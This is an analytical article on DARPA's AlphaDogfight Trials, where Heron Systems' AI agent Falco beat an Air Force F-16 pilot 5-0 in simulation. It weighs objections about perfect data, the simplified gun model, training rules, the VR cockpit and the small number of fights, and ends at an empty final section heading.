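# The AlphaDogfight Trials: objections to the AI's 5–0 win over an F-16 pilot, and the replies

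## What was the contest, and what did the AI win?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a simulated air combat competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams each built an agent, an AI program that flies a fighter aircraft without human help, and the agents fought duels against one another. Heron Systems, a small company, built the winning agent, Falco. On 20 August 2020, Falco won all five of its duels against a US Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset. DARPA identified the pilot only by the call sign Banger.

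### The rules of the fight

A dogfight is close-range combat between aircraft that can see each other, and pilots call the skills it needs basic fighter maneuvers. Much of it depends on the merge, when two opposing fighters meet and pass each other. Both pilots then turn to point their noses back at the opponent, which often leads to another merge. A pilot who gains a few degrees each time can end up behind the other aircraft with an easy shot. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander compares the best pilots to chess players who think two or three merges ahead. The commander also explains the hard deck, a minimum altitude that represents the ground in a practice fight. It is usually set 5,000 feet above the real ground, and a pilot who drops below it loses.

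The simulated version was simpler. Both aircraft were F-16s in JSBSim, an open-source program that models how an aircraft flies, and each began with a stock of health. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describe the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside the opponent's weapon cone, a narrow cone ahead of the nose that stood in for a gun. It lost the fight if its health ran out or if it went below a hard deck of 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

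### Why DARPA held the trials

The trials were a preliminary step for a larger DARPA program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). In the ACE concept, an AI handles the flying and shooting in a dogfight while the pilot on board thinks about the wider battle and supervises other aircraft, which only works if pilots trust the AI. ACE was also supposed to end with AI agents flying full-size aircraft, so DARPA had good reason to test first in simulation whether an agent could dogfight at all.

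The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the events. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the laboratory's account and call the trials a "risk-reduction effort" for ACE. They list three questions that the trials were meant to answer:

1. Is it possible to teach an AI algorithm to fight within visual range?
2. Can DARPA engage a diverse set of companies, including ones that are not traditional defense contractors?
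3. Can a novel program structure (here, a competition) speed up the development of new AI technology?

DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three questions. APL had a stake in that answer, though an outsider can fairly easily check the first two against the results. None of the three questions is about whether an AI would beat a pilot in a real aircraft.

Colonel Dan Javorsek, the program manager and a former F-16 pilot, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot" and eventually of fighter pilots in general. DARPA chose dogfighting partly for this reason. Pope and colleagues point out that pilots have to master basic fighter maneuvers before they move on to harder missions such as escorting other aircraft, so ACE started the AI in the same place. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA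 office responsible for the trials, gave a technical reason in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, calling dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". He thought machines were still far from able to handle the more strategic side of air combat.

### Eight teams, and how Heron trained Falco

The eight teams were Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science, Aurora Flight Sciences and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. They ranged in size from one of the world's largest defense contractors to a firm of four people. Heron had about 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020).

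At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams flew simulated F-15s against opponents that APL had written. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The teams' agents struggled to fly the aircraft, and Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes them repeatedly crashing into the ground. By the second trial, in January 2020, the aircraft was the F-16 and the agents flew much better. Javorsek told Aviation Week that pilots thought the flying looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers. The pandemic then delayed the final from April to August and moved it from Las Vegas to a livestream. APL used some of the extra time to hold a round in May in which the agents fought each other.

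Falco learned to fly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulation and receives numerical rewards for good results, and training adjusts it so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Rewarding only damage to the opponent would give a beginner little to learn from, because it almost never gets an opponent into the weapon cone. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate achievements, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low.

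Heron trained Falco mainly in what it called a league. Aviation Week reports that Falco fought billions of dogfights against 102 different agents during its roughly five weeks of training. These agents differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited the league with making it robust against any opponent, "including the human".

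The "billions of dogfights" figure probably needs correcting. Aviation Week also puts Falco's experience at the equivalent of 30 years in an F-16, and a billion fights in 30 years would last less than a second each. The article separately mentions at least 4 billion "training examples", which were more likely single moments of flying than whole fights. Falco made about ten control decisions per second, so 4 billion of them would come to roughly 13 years in the air, which is at least in the same range as 30. Either figure is far more practice than any human pilot gets.

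Heron's vice president of research, Brett Darcey, gave another explanation for the win in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. He told Host that Heron had used reinforcement learning for everything, from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while other teams relied on expert systems (rules that people write by hand) or on hybrids. This can only be part of the explanation, because Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, also used reinforcement learning throughout. It had three separately trained sub-agents and a fourth trained program that chose between them ten times a second.

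### The knockout rounds

The final event ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the first day counted for 20% of the score and the second for 80%. The top four teams went through to a knockout on the third day, with 20 fights per match. Each of these fights began from a neutral position, with neither aircraft at an advantage.

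Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in one semifinal, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2 in the other. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. By the Center for Public Integrity's count, Heron's agent, Falco, scored 213 kills and died 16 times in its fights with other AI agents.

Falco won most of these fights by turning straight at the opponent and doing its damage from the front, sometimes finishing the fight in a single pass. Lockheed Martin's agent usually did not survive the first pass. Pope and colleagues write that Falco tended to have only a little health left after those fights, and that their own agent generally got the better position when it did survive the first pass. Their agent lost, so they have some reason to describe the fights this way. If they are right, many of the fights were closer than one would guess from the 16–4 score.

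They blame the loss on how they trained the agent. For part of the training, they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health, and they suspect this taught the agent to put too much weight on its position for the next exchange and too little on winning the current one. The agent seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Falco kept attacking.

### Falco against Banger

Banger had strong credentials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as an operational pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Banger had also recently graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, roughly its version of the Navy's Top Gun school.

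The match consisted of five fights, again from neutral starts, at varying altitudes. Falco won the first four as it had beaten the other agents, with what DeMay and colleagues call "quick kills at the merge". Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, began with more or less standard F-16 tactics, tried to evade the head-on attacks, and lasted a little longer each time. Falco did not learn during the event, so only Banger could adapt.

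Before the fifth fight, Banger told viewers that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working". The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), drawing on the live commentary, reports that Banger then turned hard, at up to 9 G (nine times the force of gravity), and dived to try to drag Falco towards the ground. Banger got through the early merges for the first time. DeMay and colleagues put this down to "aggressive out-of-plane maneuvering", which means turning in a different geometric plane so the opponent cannot simply pull its nose around onto the target.

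Going low was a reasonable tactic. Bell told Aviation Week that Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost 50% of defensive situations in earlier trials, and that Heron had worked to fix this before the final. Bell thought Banger dived to exploit the old weakness. On the broadcast, Banger explained the dive mostly as a way to stay out of the area in front of Falco's nose. Falco did not hit the deck. The two aircraft circled at 9 G near the bottom of the permitted airspace, in the kind of fight that the faster-turning aircraft wins. Within seconds of Banger's plan appearing to work, Falco got behind him and scored the kill.

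The Navy commander writing in The War Zone counted 15 valid gun employments for Falco over the five fights and none for Banger. In this simulation, a gun employment meant getting the opponent into the weapon cone. The count is more informative than the 5–0 score because a pilot can lose five close fights, but in these Banger never did any damage.

The length of the contest is less clear. Pressman (2020) wrote in Fortune, in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, that the AI "won all five rounds in under two minutes", which could mean in total or per round. Aviation Week reported that the whole contest was "over in just 10 min." The two figures are compatible if Pressman meant each round, or if Aviation Week included the breaks. Timing the fights in the YouTube recording would settle the question. The first begins about 4 hours and 40 minutes in, according to the slides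 in Javorsek (2021), *Air Combat Simulation and Training*.

Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0 at the final event, with a mixture of head-on and side shots. So the result does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to Heron's program, Falco, but it could still depend on the conditions, which were the same for both agents.

There was no prize money. Heron received Javorsek's old flight helmet, with the company's logo added.

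Javorsek also said that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". The main objections are these:

- Falco had perfect state information, meaning exact, noise-free data on the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft at every moment.
- The weapon cone was much simpler than a real gun.
- Falco relied on forward-quarter shots, which are gun shots at an opponent from ahead, and training rules bar pilots from practising them.
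- Banger was flying in an unfamiliar virtual-reality cockpit.
- A one-on-one duel with guns is a small and unusual part of air combat.

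## How much did perfect information and a simplified gun help the AI?

### What each agent knew about its opponent

The complaint about perfect state information is easy to check, because Lockheed Martin's team published a list of the data the simulator supplied in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). Every agent received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude (where the aircraft was pointing and how far it was banked), rates of rotation and remaining health. The simulator added no sensor noise and ran at 50 steps per second, so an agent could use new, exact data at every step. Each agent also received similar data on its own aircraft, plus details such as fuel, thrust and control surface positions.

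Lockheed Martin's agent used these data to calculate other quantities, such as the angle between its own nose and the opponent. For many of the values, it also tracked the change over the previous ten steps (a fifth of a second). The rotation data were probably among the most useful, because a fighter has to bank before it can turn hard in a new direction. A roll is therefore an early sign of the next turn, and the agent had the opponent's exact roll rate.

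The list of data the agents received does not include the opponent's stick and throttle movements, so the opponent's next move was still unknown. Ben Bell of Heron told Aviation Week that Falco made no explicit prediction of where either aircraft would go.

A pilot has to get most of this information by looking. The Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone explains that a pilot making a gun attack has to continuously work out the plane in which the opponent is moving, the range, and the lead (how far ahead of the opponent to aim). The pilot also has to avoid hitting the other aircraft and keep checking the instruments, because a modern fighter's computerized controls give little physical feel for how hard the aircraft is working. Falco could not lose sight of Banger, but keeping an opponent in view is physically difficult for a pilot. The commander says a stiffer neck is part of the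 reason for fighting the jet differently now than as a junior officer.

### A cone in place of a gun

Pope and colleagues define the weapon cone as 2 degrees wide, which means 1 degree to either side of the nose. (Aviation Week calls it a "1-deg. cone", presumably measuring from the center line.) It did damage only between 500 and 3,000 feet. An opponent inside it at a distance of d feet lost health at this rate:

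damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate was zero at 3,000 feet and rose steadily to 1 per second at 500 feet, the closest permitted range. Each aircraft started with a health of 1, so one second of perfect aim at 500 feet would destroy an undamaged opponent.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a combined closing speed of 900 knots, or about 1,520 feet per second. They cross the 2,500 feet of the damage zone in about 1.6 seconds. The average damage rate over that distance is 0.5 per second, so an aircraft that keeps its nose on the opponent throughout does about 82% of the damage needed to destroy it. At any closing speed below about 740 knots, the same pass would be fatal.

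This arithmetic also helps to explain Heron's win over Lockheed Martin, whose agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet. An aircraft crosses the last 300 feet of the damage zone in a fraction of a second, but the damage rate there is close to its maximum. At 740 knots, an aircraft that aims perfectly all the way in does 1.0 of damage and wins, while one that breaks off at 800 feet does about 0.77 and leaves its opponent alive with 0.23. This case is simplified, but it fits the narrow wins that Pope and colleagues describe. They also report that Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco overall, but did less damage per shot because it fired from farther away.

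The cone left out much of what makes a real gun difficult to use. The damage formula depends only on distance, so the shells' flight time, the lead and the spread of the shots apparently played no part. If a shell takes half a second to arrive, a target flying at 450 knots moves about 380 feet in that time, more than seven times the length of an F-16. A pilot shooting from the side therefore has to aim well ahead of the target, while an agent in the simulator only had to point at it. Lead matters less in a head-on attack, where the target is flying roughly along the line of fire. Since Falco did most of its damage from the front, I suspect the missing spread helped it more than the missing lead did.

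The Navy commander calls a real forward-quarter shot "low probability" even when the gun envelope lasts around three seconds, about twice as long as in the 900-knot example.

There was no trigger either. Bell told Aviation Week that this meant the teams did not have to teach an agent when to fire, for which the training data are "really sparse". It also meant that ammunition could not run out and that a badly timed burst carried no penalty.

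The simulator's standard reward also encouraged early attacks. Pope and colleagues give it as the opponent's accumulated damage, averaged over 300 seconds, so damage in the first pass counted for almost the whole fight. Teams could write their own rewards, as Lockheed Martin did, so it is unclear how much the standard one shaped Falco.

Both sides had the same cone, but it made the fight depend heavily on pointing the nose precisely, which is where exact data help most. At 1,000 feet, the cone extends only about 17 feet to either side of its center line, so an agent that misjudged its opponent's position by 20 feet could aim exactly where it intended and still do no damage. The fifth fight supports this objection less, because Falco won it by out-turning Banger and getting behind him, which takes less precision than a head-on pass.

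### Smooth control at ten decisions per second

Heron's own explanation for Falco's aim was that it adjusted its controls less often. Bell said that many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times per second, against Falco's 10, or about 80 times against 16 in the 1.6-second pass above. Because each of Falco's decisions lasted longer, Bell said, it had to work out its trajectory for the next three seconds to keep an opponent in the cone. Bell added that Heron's strategy emphasized smoothness. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew at each other, both did damage, but only the rival's nose drifted off target, for fractions of a second.

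Bell was right that Lockheed Martin's agent moved its controls at 50 Hz, but it is less clear whether the rate itself made the difference. Pope and colleagues tested an early version of their agent with one sub-agent running at 10 Hz, then a version with a 50 Hz replacement. Against three test opponents, the first version had 52 more wins than losses and the second had 56 more. The replacement also had a new penalty for getting too close and only a week of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. Still, it gives no sign that 10 Hz is better in general, and Heron's emphasis on smoothness may have mattered more than the rate.

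Smoothness mainly explains why Falco beat other agents. One version of the Lockheed Martin paper describes its agent as one of four that beat the pilot 5–0. Only the top four teams were offered such a match, so this would include Aurora's agent, which Falco had beaten easily. A later version mentions only Lockheed Martin's own result, so the count may be wrong. If it is right, an agent did not need Falco's aim to sweep a human pilot under these conditions. All four agents had the exact data and the weapon cone, but they also had a computer's speed and consistency, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each of these helped.

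### Did Banger have the same information?

APL answered the charge of unequal information by pointing to the pilot's display. DeMay and colleagues write that the laboratory designed the virtual-reality system to match the information the agent received, and that current and former pilots helped refine it over several rounds. The display showed both aircraft's health, the distance to the opponent, the closing speed, the relative altitude and an enlarged stick-figure drawing of the enemy aircraft. Pope and colleagues add that an icon pointed towards the opponent whenever it was out of view, and the whole view flashed red when the pilot was being hit.

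In some ways, Banger had more help than a pilot gets in a real dogfight, where opponents have no health bar and a pilot who loses sight of one usually has no arrow to find it again. So he wasn't relying on eyesight alone against Falco's perfect information.

But Banger couldn't use the data on his display as quickly as Falco could use its inputs. Falco took in all its numbers at once, at every decision. Banger had to look at a symbol, understand it, and then move the stick, while also watching the other aircraft. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to even a simple visual signal, which is about an eighth of a pass that lasts 1.6 seconds. Some of the data also reached Banger in a less precise form. For example, a drawing of a banked aircraft shows its roll less precisely than the exact angle and rate that Falco received.

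One could reply that this is a real advantage of machines, and that an AI in a real cockpit would also read its data faster than a pilot. That seems right to me about speed.

The Navy commander makes a similar point about missiles and expects that an AI with only the data in today's cockpit could take a valid shot faster than a human.

Giving both sides exact data through a matched display makes the contest more even, but no more realistic. DeMay and colleagues concede this in their conclusion, writing that the top agents beat expert pilots "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The commander also thought that supplying an AI with equally good data in a real fight was "not a small undertaking".

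The most direct test would be to repeat the match with errors, delays and gaps in the agent's data. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information and partial or estimated knowledge of the opponent as future work. They also proposed domain randomization, which means varying the simulation at random during training so that an agent cannot rely on fixed conditions. The 2020 results do not show whether an agent trained this way would lose only a little accuracy or have to give up the head-on attack altogether.

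### Where the data came from in real flight

In September 2023, AI agents in the ACE program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 test aircraft, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents still did not have to find their opponent. According to The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time, said the team had fitted both aircraft with pods to create a data link. The crewed F-16 sent its own state, including its position, to the X-62A, which passed it on to the agents, whereas a real enemy would not share this information.

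Hefron said that this had been the plan from the start, and that the data were not as clean as in a simulation because "there is still noise in that data". Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force's Test Pilot School, called the data "perfect state data" at the same press event. Hefron's description is more specific, but both men agreed that the agents had not yet had to sense an opponent for themselves. Valpiani defended the choice, saying that guaranteed good data let the team study how real flight differed from simulation before adding the problem of sensing.

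*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the opponent's state at perhaps fewer than 100 parameters, while sensors could produce megabits per second. Somebody has to decide how to convert the sensor data into something like those parameters before an agent can use it, and the conversion can introduce errors.

The X-62A took a step in this direction in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38, a crewed jet trainer, over eight flights. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracked the T-38 by its heat and fed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into a "tactical intercept position". The Air Force's announcement, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, also describes the agents as using infrared data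 in real time. Lockheed Martin makes both the pod and the agent. Neither announcement gives the number of failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from them.

Accounts differ slightly on how this compared with earlier tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) states that previous tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports Kohler as saying that human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the AI did so itself in 2026. Hefron's account of the data link is probably the best guide to the 2023 dogfights, since he ran the program and was answering a question directly about this. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* also describes the two aircraft as exchanging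 data throughout.

An intercept is much easier for an aircraft's sensors than a dogfight. The aircraft has to reach a position from which it could identify or attack a target, and it can usually keep the target ahead of it as it approaches. Neither announcement describes the T-38 as trying to escape or fight back. In a dogfight, the opponent repeatedly passes close by and disappears behind the wing or tail. A radar in the nose covers only a cone-shaped area ahead, so it loses an opponent that moves to the side or behind. Cameras all around the aircraft could keep the opponent in view, but a flat image does not directly give the range and closing speed needed for a gun attack.

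The Air Force is adding more sensors. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the X-62A should have a new radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, by the end of 2026, and that more elaborate tests should resume in early 2027. The Air Force is also modifying six other F-16s under a separate project, VENOM. Hefron said in 2024 that these would be able to sense their surroundings in ways that the X-62A could not. The Air Force announced the start of their flight tests in July 2026.

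## Was the match fair to the human pilot?

### Why pilots do not practise head-on gun attacks

Falco won its first four fights against Banger mainly with forward-quarter shots, which the Air Force does not let its pilots practise against each other. The limits are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which came out six weeks before the match and also covers Banger's service, the Air National Guard. Its replacement, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), keeps them.

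The simpler limit is a minimum distance of 500 feet between fighters in a normal daytime practice fight, or 1,000 feet for student pilots.

The other limit is based on the aspect angle, which is the angle at the target between its tail and the attacker. An attacker directly behind the target is at 0 degrees, and one straight ahead is at 180. Within 9,000 feet, pilots have to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees, which rules out shots from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The simulator's weapon cone reached only 3,000 feet, so all of Falco's head-on hits would have broken this rule. Pilots also have to end a straight head-on missile attack before coming within 9,000 feet. They therefore get almost no practice at aiming at a nearby opponent who is aiming back.

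A pilot who kept to the 500-foot limit out of habit in this simulator would lose most of the damage they could do in a head-on pass. In the earlier example, two F-16s close head-on at 900 knots. A 9 G turn takes about 1.9 seconds to move an aircraft 500 feet sideways, and the gap shrinks by about 2,800 feet in that time. If only one aircraft turns away, it has to start near the outer edge of the damage zone, where the cone does almost no damage. If both turn away in opposite directions, they can wait until they are about 2,000 feet apart. Each could then do about 13% of the damage needed for a kill, compared with 82% for an aircraft that keeps aiming until 500 feet. These figures ignore the time it takes to roll and build up G, so the real loss would be somewhat larger.

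The limits exist mainly to prevent collisions. The Center for Public Integrity gives a second reason, which is that a pilot who destroys an opponent at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. It also reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision in its fights with other agents. At the closing speed above, two aircraft cover that distance in less than a tenth of a second.

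The simulator apparently did not penalize flying dangerously close to the opponent. Aviation Week reports that the simulator had no safety "bubble" around each aircraft, and Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways to lose. Lockheed Martin penalized its agent for getting too close only when it was behind its opponent, to stop it from overshooting. Two of the agent's three sub-agents had rewards that ignored the aspect angle, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

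The Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone says most pilots don't have the habit of trying a forward-quarter shot as they approach the merge, because they can't train for it. The commander considers even a gun shot from behind difficult, although the attacker closes slowly there. In a head-on pass, a pilot has about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot, fire and avoid hitting the other aircraft. The commander expected an AI to spend no effort on self-preservation at that point.

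Banger gave Aviation Week much the same explanation after the match. He said he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, or taking a high-aspect gun shot, and that "the AI would exploit that".

### Did Falco cheat?

The head-on attacks were fair in one sense, because Falco did not break the rules of the contest. The training rules were not part of the contest, and the weapon cone worked the same way for both sides.

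Colonel Javorsek of DARPA went further and told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the training limits. This is probably fair for the distance limit, although one aircraft alone can bring both within 500 feet. It is less convincing for the gun limit, because Banger never got Falco into his weapon cone and so could at most have tried to break that limit.

But Banger's tactic in the fifth fight would have broken other training rules. Below 5,000 feet, the U.S. Air Force requires a defending fighter to stay level or climb, and it ends most practice fights after half a turn. Banger dived towards a hard deck of 1,000 feet and then circled near it at 9 G. If that deck represented height above the ground, he was also using a tactic he could not have practised in a real F-16.

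The second complaint is that Falco used head-on attacks, which pilots do not train to make. This is correct. Falco had practised these attacks throughout its training, while Banger had flown the F-16 for over 2,000 hours under rules that kept him from trying them. The score therefore partly reflects a difference in practice. The Air Force could reduce that difference by letting pilots practise head-on attacks in simulators, where they can collide safely.

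It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, a rival entrant, described Falco's head-on attack as difficult to execute (GTRI, 2020). While building their own agent, the institute's researchers had interviewed fighter pilots, who said the key to winning was to get behind the opponent and stay there. Banger avoided the early head-on attacks only in the fifth fight, and Falco then won by getting behind him. That is some evidence that Falco could also win the kind of fight that pilots do train for, but it is a single fight.

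The usual reply to this objection is correct that training rules do not apply in war, but collisions and debris are still dangers in a real fight. An attacker who closes to 500 feet may kill the opponent and then fly into the wreckage. A fairer simulation would have left out the training rules and counted a collision as a loss for both sides.

Banger told Aviation Week that, in combat against a single enemy, he "would love to have" an autonomous system take the high-aspect shot. He was describing a separate aircraft, which could take the risk without a person on board. He also said it would show "a lack of integrity" to claim he didn't trust the AI's fine control after what he had seen.

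Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the aircraft's value. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Ben Bell of Heron said Falco put equal weight on damaging the opponent and avoiding damage, so it would take "a 51% chance of scoring a kill" on the way into a neutral merge.

This is a sensible policy in a tournament, where a death loses one point and a kill earns one. It might also make sense for a cheap drone fighting an expensive jet, but it would be a terrible policy for a pilot. If the other 49% is the chance of dying, a pilot who accepted those odds five times would have about a 3% chance of surviving all five fights. The remark describes the lowest odds Falco would accept, and its usual odds against other agents were much better.

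It also fits poorly with the ACE concept, in which the AI flies an aircraft with a pilot inside. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety, and that a tactic can be effective even if it scares pilots. That is true, but a pilot on board would have good reason to object to a 49% chance of dying. Pope and colleagues suggested that their agent would make a better co-pilot or wingman where survival comes first, because it put more weight on position. Their agent had just lost to Falco, and nobody had yet tested either agent with survival as the goal.

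### The headset and the practice time

Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset. Sandboxx News reports that Bell said this put the human pilot at a disadvantage, since a headset does not compare well with a real sky. Bell's company had just won, so he had no obvious reason to excuse the pilot's loss. GTRI similarly notes that fighter pilots do not typically train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in their own environment. GTRI had finished sixth of the eight teams, so it had a little more reason to play down the result.

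Pope and colleagues are more positive about the cockpit, calling it "high-fidelity" and writing that it let the pilot follow the opponent by eye as in a real engagement. They are not neutral either, because their agent had also beaten a pilot in it.

The headset probably made it harder to see what Falco was about to do. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor and former F-16 pilot, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is seeing what the opponent is doing. Pilots look for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, because these reveal its next move. A typical consumer headset in 2020 showed roughly 15 pixels per degree, about a quarter of what good eyesight can resolve. On such a headset, an F-16 seen head-on from 3,000 feet would be only about 10 pixels wide, making the start of a roll hard to spot. APL may have used a sharper headset, and the enlarged drawing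 of the enemy aircraft on the display must have helped, but reading a drawing is a different skill from the one Banger had learned.

There seems to be no public record of how long Banger had to get used to this setup. DeMay and colleagues do not say whether he was among the pilots who helped refine the display, and the press coverage gives no practice time. Unfamiliarity with the headset would be a much better excuse for the loss after a single afternoon of practice than after 50 hours.

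In either case, Falco had far more experience of this particular fight. It had trained entirely in the simulator, with the same aircraft model and weapon cone used in the match. Banger's 2,000 hours were in a real F-16 with a real gun, and some of what he knew did not carry over to the simulator. The agents may also have practiced against people, since Pope and colleagues mention scrimmages against "expert human fighter pilots" during the program.

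### What Banger gained from the simulation

The simulation also spared Banger the physical strain of high-G flight. At 9 G, a head and helmet that together weigh 15 pounds feel like 135. The Navy commander writes in The War Zone that a pilot has to tense every muscle in the legs and abdomen and control their breathing to avoid blacking out. The commander once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Banger flew the fifth fight, a long circle at 9 G, while sitting in a chair.

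A pilot in a real F-16 would have been more tired by then and might have had to ease the turn. An AI would not tire, so a real fight would probably have favored Falco more. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Falco kept within the F-16's normal limits, so it did not fly beyond what a crewed jet can do.

The missing g-forces also took away some information. A pilot can feel roughly how hard a real aircraft is turning, though less clearly in a modern fighter. In the simulator, Banger had to read the G off his display while trying to watch Falco. This disadvantage seems small compared with the benefit of being spared several minutes of hard physical work.

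Banger's other advantage was that he could learn, while the teams could not retrain their agents during the event. He had also watched Falco's earlier fights, but Falco had no information about him.

Five short fights gave Banger little time to find a weakness, though, and he had to guess which weaknesses were still there. His dive in the last fight, for example, might have worked against an earlier version of Heron's agent. With 50 fights against an unchanging opponent, he could have tested many more ideas, and any tactic that worked once would have had a good chance of working again. The match therefore shows how Falco did against a skilled pilot who was new to it, as an enemy pilot would be at first. It is much weaker evidence of how Falco would do once pilots had studied it.

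### How much can five fights show?

Five losses in a row look decisive, but they leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose that Banger had the same chance p of winning each fight, and that the fights were independent. The chance of losing all five is then

(1 − p)⁵

A pilot with about a 45% chance of winning each round would lose 5–0 about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard (one-sided), the score only rules out a win chance higher than that. A pilot who was exactly Falco's equal would lose 5–0 about once in 32 matches.

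The organizers could have got a much tighter estimate with more fights. The agents fought each other 20 times per match in the knockout rounds, and 20 straight losses by the pilot would have lowered the upper limit on the pilot's chance of winning a fight to about 14%. Lowering it below 10% would have taken 29 straight losses.

The assumption that the fights were independent is also doubtful. Banger changed his tactics between fights, so his chances were probably better in the fifth than in the first. And if he lost the first four for the same reason, those losses are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The calculation also applies only to Banger. Another pilot might have been better at head-on attacks or more used to headsets, and fights against one person can't show how much pilots differ.

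The Navy commander's 15–0 gun count is stronger evidence because it covers what happened within each fight. If each of the 15 chances to shoot had been equally likely to go to either side, the AI would get all 15 about once in 33,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence, since an aircraft in a good position may get several chances in a row. But an evenly matched pilot would normally have got at least one chance in five fights, even while losing them all.

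The pilot's score of zero is also better supported than the AI's five. Sandboxx News, Center for Public Integrity and Air & Space Forces Magazine all report that Banger did not score a hit. Luck is therefore a weak explanation for the result, and the more serious doubts are about the conditions of the match.

### Lockheed Martin's 5–0

Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, which is the best available check on those conditions. Pope and colleagues write that the agent took aggressive shots and also took advantage when the pilot made a mistake and gave up a good position.

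It is unclear whether this pilot was Banger. He graduated from the same course as Banger, and the paper's supplement refers to matches between the top competitors and "the human USAF pilot", which suggests that one person flew them all. But the main text mentions mistakes by "human pilots", and neither the text nor the supplement gives a name or call sign. DARPA's announcement describes only Heron's match, and the schedule in Javorsek's slides lists only the top agent against a human. The match probably did happen as described, because Javorsek co-wrote the paper and would have known.

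If the pilot was Banger, he lost at least ten fights in a row in the same headset, which makes luck an even less likely explanation, but the results still depend on one person. If it was somebody else, at least two graduates of the Air Force's most demanding fighter course failed to win a fight, and Banger's personal weaknesses matter less.

In both cases, the second result makes Falco look less exceptional as an opponent for humans. Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4, so it was clearly the better agent, yet both got the maximum score against a pilot. Those scores can't show how far either agent was above human level. The cockpit, the exact data and the lack of any penalty for near-collisions were the same in both matches, so the results also can't show how much of the margin came from these conditions and how much from the agents' skill.

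A few more fights in the same headset could have helped to separate these explanations. Two pilots could have fought each other, to see whether they flew and aimed as well as they do in an ordinary simulator. Or Banger could have fought one of APL's weaker agents, such as BUD FSM, which DeMay and colleagues describe as a scripted agent meant to simulate a novice pilot. If Banger, an instructor-level pilot, had struggled against it, the cockpit would be the most likely cause. If he had beaten it easily, Falco's win would be more impressive.

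## Does a simulated gun duel say anything about real air combat?

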